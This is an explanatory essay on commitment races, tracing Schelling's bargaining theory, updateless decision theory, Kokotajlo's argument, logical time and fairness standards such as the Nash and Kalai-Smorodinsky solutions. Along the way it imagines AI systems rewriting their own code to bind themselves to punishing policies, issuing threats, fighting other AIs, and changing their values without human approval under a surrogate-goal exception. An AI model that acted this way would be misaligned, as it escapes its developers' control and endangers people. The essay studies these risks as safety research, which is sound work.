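# Early versus late commitment for AI systems in commitment races

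## Why agents may race to bind themselves first

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, though all of them would do better if all waited. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future choices that is hard to reverse. It can be an enforceable contract, a vow that would be ruinous to break, or a change that an agent makes to its own values or decision rule. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, raised such races as a danger for advanced AI systems, but the reasoning starts from the much older observation that, in bargaining, an agent that binds itself can leave its counterpart no option but to adapt. An agent's commitment power is the share of a bargain it gains because others adapt in this way.

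Commitment power tends to go to whoever commits first, so an agent that takes its time may find that others have already fixed the terms. But understanding tends to come later, so committing early may mean being bound by a choice made with little knowledge of threats and offers.

### The discarded steering wheel

The usual illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or drive straight. A driver wins by going straight while the other swerves, loses face by swerving alone, and crashes if neither swerves. Any payoffs that rank these outcomes in that order will do. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

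| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Alice drives straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Alice's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. If she thinks he will swerve with probability p, her expected payoff is p − 10(1 − p) from driving straight and −(1 − p) from swerving, so driving straight is better only when p is above 0.9. Bob faces the same calculation, and each is trying to guess what the other expects.

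Now suppose Alice pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Bob can see it. She can no longer swerve, so Bob must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. He swerves, and Alice gets her point because she gave up an option. This works only if Bob sees her do it while he still has time to steer. If he throws out his own wheel at the same moment, neither can respond to the other's commitment and both get −10, even though either commitment would have worked against a driver who still had a wheel.

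### Schelling on threats and bargains

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on such manoeuvres. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) states the central paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Merely saying so convinces nobody, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than it is worth. The buyer will therefore refuse to go above $16,000, and a seller who would rather sell at that price than not sell must accept.

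Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When each side knows the lowest terms the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it, and prefers to take it.

Two agents are dividing a pie of 10 units, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent that learns its counterpart has committed to 9 does best by asking for 1, since asking for more would leave it with nothing. Against a commitment to 6, it does best by asking for 4. Every pair of positive demands that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own demand alone, so the rules don't determine who gets the larger piece. An agent can secure the larger piece by committing to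 a larger demand, provided the other learns of the commitment before choosing its own demand.

Schelling also saw how this fails. If the two parties bargain by letter and the oath binds once signed, one party may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then committed to incompatible positions and there is no sale, just as two agents who separately commit to 9 units of the pie, or even to 6, end up with nothing. Poor communication can also favour one side. A party known to be out of reach cannot learn of a rival's commitment, so the rival cannot deter it.

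Threats also need commitment because carrying them out would often hurt both sides, as with a ruinous strike over a few cents of wages. Once such a threat has failed, the threatener has no reason to go through with it, and a counterpart who understands this will ignore it. The threatener therefore has an incentive to bind itself beforehand, hoping that the counterpart will give in and the threat will never have to be carried out. Potential victims can bind themselves too. Schelling's example is an old English law that made it a grave offence to buy off pirates raiding the coast. Although the law looks cruel to the people under attack, it leaves pirates with little to gain by demanding money, because their victims dare not pay.

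Human commitments can be undone or evaded, however. The house seller can look for the third party to the bet and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. A negotiator can reinterpret a pledge until a concession seems to fit it. Schelling stresses that commitments are hard to establish and neither side may know exactly how strong they are. He had practical grounds for this view. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he describes getting the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

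The idea also changed game theory, the mathematical study of such situations. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), most game theorists of the 1950s used models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by cooperating and left out who moves when and who knows what. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later did much to bring timing and information back into the field, credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of being able or unable to commit.

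### Acting on an earlier prior

To commit themselves, Alice needs a wheel to throw away and the buyer needs someone to bet with. An agent might get the same effect without any device if it always acted as it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to act. Whether it does so depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing actions given its beliefs and goals. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking a given body of information into account.

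Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that the agent expects to cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action for which the agent would expect the best outcome if it learned that it had chosen that action. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends following the policy that looked best from the prior, where a policy is a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation.

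CDT and EDT give different advice in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Two isolated people who think alike must each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. EDT favours cooperation because one person's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too. CDT rejects it because neither person can influence the other. Both theories have the agent choose using everything it knows at the time. UDT agents are instead updateless, meaning they keep to the policy that looked best from an earlier prior even after learning facts that would favour another action.

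The best-known example of why an agent might want to bind itself early comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

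Paying now brings no benefit, and Omega will never return. Before the toss, however, someone who would pay could expect 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while someone who would refuse could expect $0, since no money would change hands whichever way the coin landed. Given warning, a person could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which is another form of Schelling's bet. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the coin has landed, so whether the agent pays depends only on how it makes decisions.

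An agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps its $100, although either would have committed to paying if given the chance early enough. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an EDT agent would commit at any time before learning how the coin fell. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega examined it, while its choice could still affect the prediction. A UDT agent pays without an earlier commitment. Wei Dai described UDT in August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle, according to the dates in Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*.

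The advantage of committing early depends on how accurate the agent's prior is. In a reply to Nesov, a reader proposed an opposite being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, No-mega with probability p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33 per cent. An agent that committed using a badly mistaken p would follow the wrong policy, and would keep following it even after the evidence came in.

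Threats work the same way as the coin. Suppose Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he then steals something small. CDT recommends letting it go, since revenge would now take effort and gain her nothing. UDT can recommend carrying out the threat if people seldom steal from those who are sure to retaliate, because before the theft she could expect that policy to take little effort. According to LessWrong, a UDT agent should act as though it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. An agent that becomes updateless therefore makes a great many commitments at once, including some for situations it has never thought about.

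Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, which appeared shortly before Kokotajlo's essay, that an updateless agent can act the bully in games like Chicken, because players who respond to what they learn see its policy and have to give way. Two updateless agents facing each other are in a much worse position. Each wants to understand the other fully and also to settle its own policy first, but it cannot use what it learns about the other without giving up the benefit of going first. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision" and compares it to asking people to coordinate by writing their choices on slips of paper without looking.

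### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* does not depend on UDT, though it treats the rush to become updateless as an especially dangerous case. It focuses on a simpler agent, the "consequentialist", which chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and ignores how the present incentives came about. This is narrower than the word's usual sense in ethics. Such an agent treats a danger that somebody created to extract a concession exactly as it would treat a natural one.

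Such an agent gives in to commitments it has learned about. If its counterpart has irrevocably demanded 9 units of the pie, it takes the remaining 1, however unfair the demand. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to yield without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards" for the first tendency and "bullies" for the second. When two of them interact, each can predict that the other will adapt, so the first to make a commitment the other learns about controls much of what the other does. "First" is a metaphor here, since the order depends on which agent learns about the other's commitment before making its own choice, and this may differ from the order in time.

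Suppose two such agents would split the pie 5 and 5 if both took the time to study bargaining and each other. Each could hope to get 9 by committing sooner, and each fears getting 1 if the other commits first. Kokotajlo grants that an agent will also weigh the value of learning more, but he claims that the motive to influence others leads agents to commit well before the time that would be best if they could all agree to wait. Some pairs will then commit in ignorance of each other and lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, as when two AI systems have committed to punishing unfair demands and turn out to have different standards of fairness.

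Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game. Two players take turns, and a pot grows each time one of them passes. On any turn, a player can instead end the game by taking the larger share. Both do well if they keep passing, but each wants to stop one turn before the other does, and this reasoning leads them to stop earlier and earlier, back towards the start. In a commitment race, knowledge plays the role of the pot, and the agents stop gathering it too soon.

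Kokotajlo argues that the race undermines the foresight a clever agent would need to see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. An agent under pressure to commit early does so before it has become as wise as it could be, and perhaps before it knows things that seem plain to people reading about it afterwards. This seems right, but it does not show how strong the pressure is. The essay contains no model, and an agent that expects its counterpart has already committed has good reason to hold back, since a second commitment to 9 would leave it with nothing.

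Reputation also weakens the race. Kokotajlo points out that even a consequentialist will refuse to give its lunch money to a school bully if paying would invite more bullying later. He expects the race to matter where the stakes are high enough, or reputational effects weak enough, that the stakes outweigh reputation. He adds that repeated play doesn't guarantee safety, citing the folk theorem from game theory. The theorem supports a limited version of this point, since it shows that patient players in repeated games can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones. It doesn't establish which outcome they will reach or whether the first to commit gets to choose it.

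The most contested assumption is that the counterpart gives in. Critics object that sane agents would refuse to reward such tactics and so would have no reason to race. Kokotajlo's conclusion applies to agents that fit the narrow definition, which advanced AI systems may or may not fit.

### Why the race could be worse among AI systems

People seldom bind themselves to a dangerous course of action to make others back down, and brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in most modern societies. Kokotajlo considers the objection that such threats and fights should therefore be rare among AI systems too. He gives five reasons to doubt this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

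The first is self-modification. A person cannot simply decide to be bound by a vow for life, but an AGI could bind itself to a devastating policy by altering its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, gives this premise some support by describing AI agents' software parts as open to almost arbitrary rewriting and recombination. But the survey makes this point about how quickly AI agents can adapt, and rapid adaptation does not obviously help an agent commit. An agent that can rewrite itself to make a vow can rewrite itself again to drop it, unless the first change also removes its ability or desire to do so.

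AI agents may also race to commit because their commitments could be easier to believe. A buyer has to find a bet that will convince the seller, but an AI system would need no such display if its counterpart could inspect its code or predict its reasoning accurately. Kokotajlo thinks this matters most in acausal bargaining, where agents that never communicate reach something like a deal by working out what each other would do. Bluffing is then impossible, and everyone modelling an agent's thoughts can tell if it is still thinking before it commits. The argument is weaker for ordinary dealings between AI systems that cannot see inside each other, because they would have much the same trouble as Schelling's negotiators in showing that a commitment is real.

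Kokotajlo also expects some AGIs to be harder to retaliate against than any human bully, which removes one of the main deterrents to making threats. AGIs may also have less reason to build a reputation for standing firm. If a single threat is devastating enough, avoiding it now may matter more than whatever giving in would invite later, and an AGI may not believe that there are other powerful agents around it who would exploit a show of weakness. But a system that expected to deal with many comparable systems for a long time would have as much reason as a trade union to guard its reputation.

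The last reason is that Kokotajlo wants AGI to be less prone to threats and ruinous fights than people are, and both do happen among people, especially where no authority keeps order. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he describes his own claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. Even so, he ranked the subject among the most important things to think about in a note he added in September 2020.

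## What counts as early or late

A commitment can be early in three senses that are easy to confuse. The first concerns the date on which an agent binds itself, the second how much the agent has learned and worked out by then, and the third which agent's choice responds to knowledge of the other's choice.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing the pie of 10 units. On Monday Alice, who knows little about bargaining, binds herself to demand 6 and tells nobody. On Friday Bob, who has studied bargaining for years but does not know about Alice's commitment, also binds himself to demand 6. Alice committed on an earlier date and with less knowledge. Neither came first in the order of learning, because neither choice responded to the other. Both get nothing, as if they had committed simultaneously.

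In *The Commitment Races problem*, the order of learning determines who commits early or late. Each agent learns about others and makes choices along its own "subjective timeline". Bob could decide years after Alice and still come first if she had already worked out what he would do and adapted to it.

### Logical time

That last case sounds odd because people usually learn of a choice after someone has made it. But if Bob is an AI system, his code may determine what he will demand in a given situation, and Alice can work that out before anyone runs the code. Her demand then responds to his, even though she makes hers first. Decision theorists say that Alice is later than Bob in "logical time".

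Logical time is an informal notion. One way to picture it is as a machine that proves mathematical theorems one after another, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. Every theorem was true all along, but a reasoner can use only those it has reached. An agent therefore moves forward in logical time by thinking, even if it observes nothing new. Two agents trying to predict each other are both trying to be later. In Chicken, however, being earlier is an advantage, because a driver who has correctly predicted that the other will go straight has no better option than to swerve.

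Logical time also makes updatelessness harder than it is in Counterfactual Mugging. There, an agent can calculate exactly what each policy is worth before the coin toss, because its only uncertainty is how the coin will land. Real agents also have unfinished calculations, including some about what other agents will do. To be updateless about these too (logical updatelessness), an agent has to choose its policy before it can reason as well as it later will. It must then leave many decisions to a more capable version of itself that it can't fully predict.

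*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* explores one way to do this. The agent selects its policy using an early stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. Less computation helps here because the early stage can still treat the agent's policy and another agent's prediction of it as correlated. A later stage might already have calculated the prediction and would then treat it as fixed. The drawback is that the agent chooses programs almost blindly.

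Two choices need not fall into any order. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that when programs can read each other's code, each can try to make its choice depend on the other's. If both do this by simulating each other, they never finish. A program called FairBot instead looks for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, and it cooperates with a copy of itself. RaifBot defects only if it can prove that its counterpart will defect, yet it defects against its own copy. Mutual inspection can therefore remove the need to go first, but the outcome still depends on how the designers wrote the programs.

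### Two kinds of knowledge

Kokotajlo notes that real agents must decide how long to think before they commit, and mentions game theory and the outputs of particular programs as two subjects they might think about. Game theory is general bargaining knowledge, which covers how threats, offers and conflicts work. Knowing what a particular program will output is counterpart-specific knowledge, because it concerns what one agent has committed to or will do.

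General bargaining knowledge mainly improves a commitment. An agent that has it knows that incompatible demands waste the pie, expects other agents to have different standards of fairness, and can write exceptions into its pledge. Alice can't learn Bob's demand from any of this, so her knowing it does not in itself give Bob a reason to demand more. Alice's knowledge gives Bob a reason to commit to 9 when it includes his demand, she will adapt to that demand, and he foresees this. Her knowledge weakens her in this way only if all three conditions hold.

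The online discussion *(Logical) Time is of the essence* makes a similar distinction. It begins with the worry that an AI system competing for resources on Earth uses up logical time with every computation, and so can't safely put off its important decisions. One reply is that the amount of computation doesn't matter in itself. Working out how to cool computer hardware better has almost no bearing on bargaining with distant civilisations, so an agent can do it and still put off its commitments. Thinking about those civilisations and how best to bargain with them, however, would move the agent far forward in logical time.

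That second example doesn't fit neatly on either side of the split, because much of what an agent would learn about how to bargain is general. But in acausal bargaining, an agent can know its counterparts only by working out what agents like them would do, so a better theory of bargaining is also evidence about them. The reply adds that even ordinary bargaining with AI systems on Earth might teach an agent something relevant. General knowledge can also expose an agent to threats, since a threat can't influence an agent that doesn't understand it. The two kinds of knowledge are therefore easiest to separate when the counterpart has habits or commitments that no general theory would reveal.

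### Simulating a counterpart for too long

Wei Dai gives an example of how knowledge about a specific counterpart can backfire. An AI system that simulates another agent for too long may weaken its own bargaining position, because the other agent then has an incentive to accept only a deal in its own favour.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10, and Alice simulates Bob while he is still considering what to demand. If she stops the simulation early and commits to 5, Bob may work this out and settle for the other 5. If he expects her to keep it running until he has decided, he can commit to 9 and count on her to see this and take the remaining 1. In the second case her choice responds to his, even if she started earlier and did far more computing than he did.

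*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a simpler version, in which one player either simulates the other completely or not at all. One of the paper's games has the payoffs below, with Alice's first in each cell.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot simulate Bob, he does better by playing left whatever she does. She expects this and plays down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. Suppose instead that she can simulate him for free and choose her best reply. If Bob plays left, she will still play down and he will get 1, but if he plays right, she will play up and he will get 2. Bob therefore has reason to play right, which cuts Alice's payoff from 2 to 1. The old outcome is still possible when simulation is free, but not if Alice receives even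 a small reward for simulating, because she then always does it. Simulating is optional, but once Bob has settled on playing right, Alice gains nothing by refusing to do it.

The same thing happens in Chicken. If Alice always simulates Bob, the only equilibrium left is for him to drive straight and her to swerve. This may not leave her worse off, since she might have swerved anyway.

Counterpart-specific knowledge can also help. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000, but the company could have instructed it to steal them. If she can't check, she is likely to decline, and nobody profits. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is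 the other's loss, the ability to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off. Counterpart-specific knowledge is most dangerous in games like dividing the pie, where both sides want a deal but disagree about the terms.

All these results assume that the simulator makes its best reply to whatever it sees. If Alice would demand 5 regardless, Bob would gain nothing by letting her discover that he had committed to 9.

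### Being seen and being believed

An agent that fears learning too much could refuse to look. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this with students in Copenhagen. Pairs of players divided 100 points under the same rules as the pie, and player A always made a demand before player B did. In two versions of the game, B first chose whether to see A's demand, and A knew about B's choice in only one of them. The table gives B's average earnings in points.

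| | A knew B's choice | A did not know B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| B saw A's demand | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| B refused to see it | 46.3 | 21.4 |

When A knew that B would not look, A asked for exactly half in about 90 per cent of cases. When A did not know, A asked for about 60 on average, which often clashed with the 50 or so that B asked for without looking. Refusing to look therefore helped B only when A could respond to it. This was not obvious to the players at first. In the version where A knew, fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look in the first round, but more than 85 per cent did so towards the end of the 15 rounds.

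In another version, B decided whether to look only after A had made a demand. B's behaviour soon became indistinguishable from that in the version where B decided beforehand without A knowing, so the timing made no lasting difference. Earnings are harder to compare, because B players chose for themselves whether to look and more of them refused as they gained experience. A earned almost the same on average whether B openly looked or openly refused (45.9 and 46.1 points), so B's gain from refusing came mostly from fewer failed bargains. Human players who saw a greedy demand often rejected it, whereas Kokotajlo's consequentialists would have given in.

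An early commitment that nobody sees has the same problem as B's secret refusal, but it is less clear how well the counterpart must see it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the observation removes the first mover's advantage. A follower who is sure what the leader has done will attribute any surprising signal to error, so the leader can do something else without changing the follower's response. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If players may randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the usual first-mover outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment that varied the quality of the signal and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.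 Slight noise therefore looks less damaging than the original result suggests.

The resources needed to observe a commitment may be a bigger obstacle. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action takes even a little of the follower's resources, both players get the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe it at all. An AI system that wants its commitments to influence others therefore has reason to ensure that checking them takes very few resources.

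Bob can respond to Alice's commitment whether he observes it or predicts it accurately, as long as he learns of it before he chooses. He must also believe that she will carry it out. Calendar time does matter for this second condition, because whatever binds her must still be in force when she would rather back out. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an agent might hand over false source code or change the code after sharing it, in which case simulating that code reveals nothing about the agent that actually plays. Alice's own knowledge doesn't directly affect either condition, so a foolish commitment can be as visible and binding as a wise one, though it may leave her much worse off.

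An agent can also commit very late by the calendar and still be early in logical time. The reply in *(Logical) Time is of the essence* suggests that an AI system competing on Earth could refuse to bargain with other worlds and commit itself to handing over later to a naive system that has learned nothing from the competition. The naive system would be as early in logical time as its designers were when they wrote it. It would gain commitment power only if its counterparts could predict the handover. Nobody could use what the first system had learned to decide whether to go ahead or which naive system to install, since that knowledge would then affect the commitment. The naive system would also lack any general bargaining knowledge gained in the meantime, unless its designers could pass that on without revealing anything about particular counterparts.

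## The danger of committing before understanding

An agent that commits too soon can go wrong in at least four ways. It may hold its counterpart to a standard of fairness that the counterpart doesn't share. It may lock in a demand before it can check whether its counterpart has locked in an incompatible one. It may meet a kind of counterpart it never imagined, or rule out a better arrangement it would have found later. More study would prevent some of these failures but do little about others.

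### Two standards of fairness

*The Commitment Races problem* describes a scenario in which two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, these commitments bind them to all-out war, although each only meant to defend itself.

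Both solutions are rules for picking a fair deal, given the deals available and what each side gets if there is no deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few reasonable-looking conditions single out the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and reached a different agreement. Their solution, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

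Both rules recommend equal shares when Alice and Bob are splitting an ordinary pie, but they recommend different shares when one side could gain more than the other. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 12 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice can use all 12, but Bob's hardware can use at most 6.

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Product of gains | Alice's gain as a share of her maximum | Bob's gain as a share of his maximum |
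|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | 58% | 83% |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 67% | 67% |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 75% | 50% |

The Nash solution gives Alice and Bob 6 each, which maximizes the product of their payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 8 and Bob 4, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could get.

An intelligent agent could defend either answer. They differ because of one of Nash's conditions, which game theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two people would settle on a certain deal, taking away deals they would not have chosen should make no difference. If Bob could use all 12 units, both rules would give 6 each. His hardware only removes divisions that give him more than 6, so on Nash's reasoning 6 each is still fair. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped this condition. Their rule depends on the most Bob could get, which his hardware has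 halved.

Suppose Alice has vowed to punish anyone who demands more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them, and Bob has made the same vow with the Nash solution. Alice asks for 8, which Bob regards as bullying because the Nash solution gives her only 6. Bob asks for 6, which Alice regards as bullying because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him only 4. They go to war over 2 units. If they had picked each other's standards, Alice would have asked for 6 and Bob for 4, and they would not have fought because 2 units would have been left over. Different standards cause a clash only when each side's standard favours that side. Agents that choose before they know whom they will face might happen to pick standards that don't clash, but an agent that knows its own circumstances has a reason to prefer the standard that gives it more.

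Agreeing on the formula isn't enough either. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but Alice wrongly believes that Bob's hardware can use only 6 units when it can use all 12. She will ask for 8 and he will ask for 6, just as before.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, produced a mild version of this failure with small learning systems. In one of their games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives one player 4 and the other 1, which is the highest total. The other gives each player 2, which is best for the worse-off player. In games with only one sensible way to cooperate, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In games like this one, separately trained agents did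 slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard for choosing between the options, and much worse if they didn't.

In another of the games, where players collect coins on a grid, agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished their counterpart for moves that followed an impartial standard. The games were very simple, and the agents had learned their habits without making any commitments, but the misunderstanding is the same as in Kokotajlo's example.

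The researchers then let agents switch between several standards, which made cooperation more common but also made the flexible agents easier to exploit. An agent willing to follow either of two standards will end up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on.

### Locking in before checking

Agents can also clash without disagreeing about fairness, because each wants more than half. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each can verify what the other has done, but only after a delay. If both lock in their demands during the delay, they will find out too late that the demands add up to 120 per cent.

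Neither AI is hiding anything here, and the verification works. Verification even adds to the danger, because it makes committing to a demand worthwhile, while the delay means that each AI could be first, as far as it can tell.

The natural fix is a clause that withdraws an AI's demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni points out that the AIs might reject such a clause. Each may reason that if its counterpart expects it to back down, the counterpart will demand more, so it should stick to an unconditional demand.

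A small example shows that this reasoning is not foolish. Alice and Bob are dividing a pie of 10, and each must demand 6, either firmly or with a withdrawal clause. An agent with the clause settles for 4 if the other's demand is firm. If both have the clause, assume both withdraw and take 5 each. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob is firm | Bob has the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is firm | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
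| Alice has the clause | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

This is another game of Chicken, with using the clause in place of swerving. If Alice thinks Bob will be firm with probability r, her expected payoff is 6(1 − r) from being firm and 4r + 5(1 − r) from using the clause. Being firm is better if r is below 20 per cent. If Alice and Bob each put the other's probability of being firm below that level, both will be firm and get nothing. The clause protects an agent that uses it, but the agents may now race to commit without one.

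Bob can see neither Alice's demand nor her clause during the delay, so the clause will encourage him to be firm only if he predicts it. AIs that reason in similar ways might predict it quite well. Both would know about the danger from general bargaining knowledge, but neither can learn from it what the other has already locked in. They would need either faster verification or a reason to believe the other will wait.

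### A counterpart nobody imagined

In that example, Alice at least knew that Bob might be firm and could estimate how likely it was. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent that can't make such an estimate because the crucial possibility has never occurred to it. They call this unawareness and compare it to playing a board game without knowing one of the rules until halfway through.

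Their example is a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who foresees her whole policy. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor drives straight, and −10 if they crash.

A normal predictor predicts Alice's policy and chooses its best response. If Alice would swerve on seeing it drive straight, it drives straight and she gets −1. If she would drive straight regardless, it swerves and she gets 0. An updateless Alice who knows only about normal predictors will therefore adopt the policy of always driving straight.

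There is also a "crazy" predictor, who drives straight whatever Alice's policy is. If the predictor is crazy with probability p, always driving straight is worth −10p to Alice, because she crashes into the crazy type and gets 0 against the normal one. A policy of swerving whenever the predictor drives straight is worth −1, because both types then drive straight. Swerving is better if p is above 1/10. If Alice knew about both types, she could estimate p and choose accordingly.

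But Alice has never thought of the crazy type, so it is missing from her prior rather than included with a low probability. She therefore expects a payoff of 0 from always driving straight, and she commits to that policy. Then she sees the predictor drive straight. By her understanding of the game this was impossible, because any predictor who foresaw her policy would have swerved.

She only now realizes that some predictors never swerve, and she asks what probability she should have given them at the outset. Macé and colleagues use 1/2 as an illustration, which they admit is unrealistic. At that probability, the policy she chose was worth −5 and the alternative −1. She now wishes she had committed to swerving, but if her commitment is binding, she will crash.

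Alice regrets the policy itself, not just its result. An updateless agent expects to lose sometimes, as when it hands Omega $100 after the coin has landed tails, but still endorses its policy because the policy was a good bet. If Alice had decided on reflection that the probability of a crazy predictor was only 5 per cent, always driving straight would have been worth −0.5, and she would still have preferred it to swerving, even with a crash in front of her. With the probability at 1/2, however, she thinks the policy was a bad bet from the start. Macé and colleagues would let her revise both her prior and her policy at this point, although a normal predictor could then profit by driving straight to make her revise them.

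"Crazy" counterparts may be more common than the word suggests. The term covers any predictor who drives straight whatever Alice would do, including one who does so by mistake. Macé and colleagues think such a predictor is quite unlikely in this game. They find it more plausible that an agent will meet a counterpart who committed itself because of an idea of fairness the agent hadn't conceived of. Bob's vow would look like this to an Alice who had never heard of the Nash solution. A sane agent that had bound itself before learning anything about Alice would also look crazy to her. Since a commitment race gives every agent a reason to bind itself that early, crazy types could be much more common in a race than among agents that had taken their time.

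Alice could try to protect herself by reserving some probability for counterparts she hasn't thought of. If she reserved more than 10 per cent and assumed that all of them would drive straight whatever she did, she would swerve. But she has no particular reason to assume this, since some of them might reward firmness, like the No-mega who pays only those who would refuse Omega. Knowing that her prior is incomplete gives her a reason to be careful about binding herself, but she can't work out from that alone which policy is the careful one.

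Thinking for longer would help an agent come up with new hypotheses, and Macé and colleagues note that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has to think of what matters. Their example also assumes that Alice will set a sensible prior once she knows about both types. But a young AI system could know of every relevant possibility and still assign probabilities arbitrarily, or by principles it would reject on reflection.

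### Better arrangements ruled out

Even if a bad commitment doesn't lead to a crash, it may prevent an agent from using an idea it comes across later, and the loss may go unnoticed.

In the dispute over computing power, Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide between her standard and his, which would give her 7 units on average and him 5. Both would much rather do this than fight, and neither would have to admit that their own standard was wrong. But if they made their vows before either had thought of tossing a coin, the vows will contain no exception for it.

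DiGiovanni mainly worries that crude early commitments will rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, an AI might adopt a surrogate goal, an additional goal meant to draw threats away from the things it originally cared about. But its developers, wanting to keep it aligned, might have strictly forbidden it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal because nobody would be left to approve it.

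DiGiovanni suggests that the developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check in with humans. DiGiovanni thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, though it relies on the AI to judge correctly what counts as a surrogate goal. Developers can easily write this exception, but only if they have heard of surrogate goals before they write the rule.

Waiting can also rule out options. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Once an agent cares about its surrogate goal, it has something to lose if others carry out threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to make inflated demands. It lacks that reason if it sets its demands before adopting the goal. If this is right, an AI should adopt a surrogate goal fairly early and delay its other commitments until then.

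It is hard to say how likely this kind of loss is. DiGiovanni thinks AIs are likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and argues for acting now because of how much damage the conflicts could do.

### Would a clever agent see it coming?

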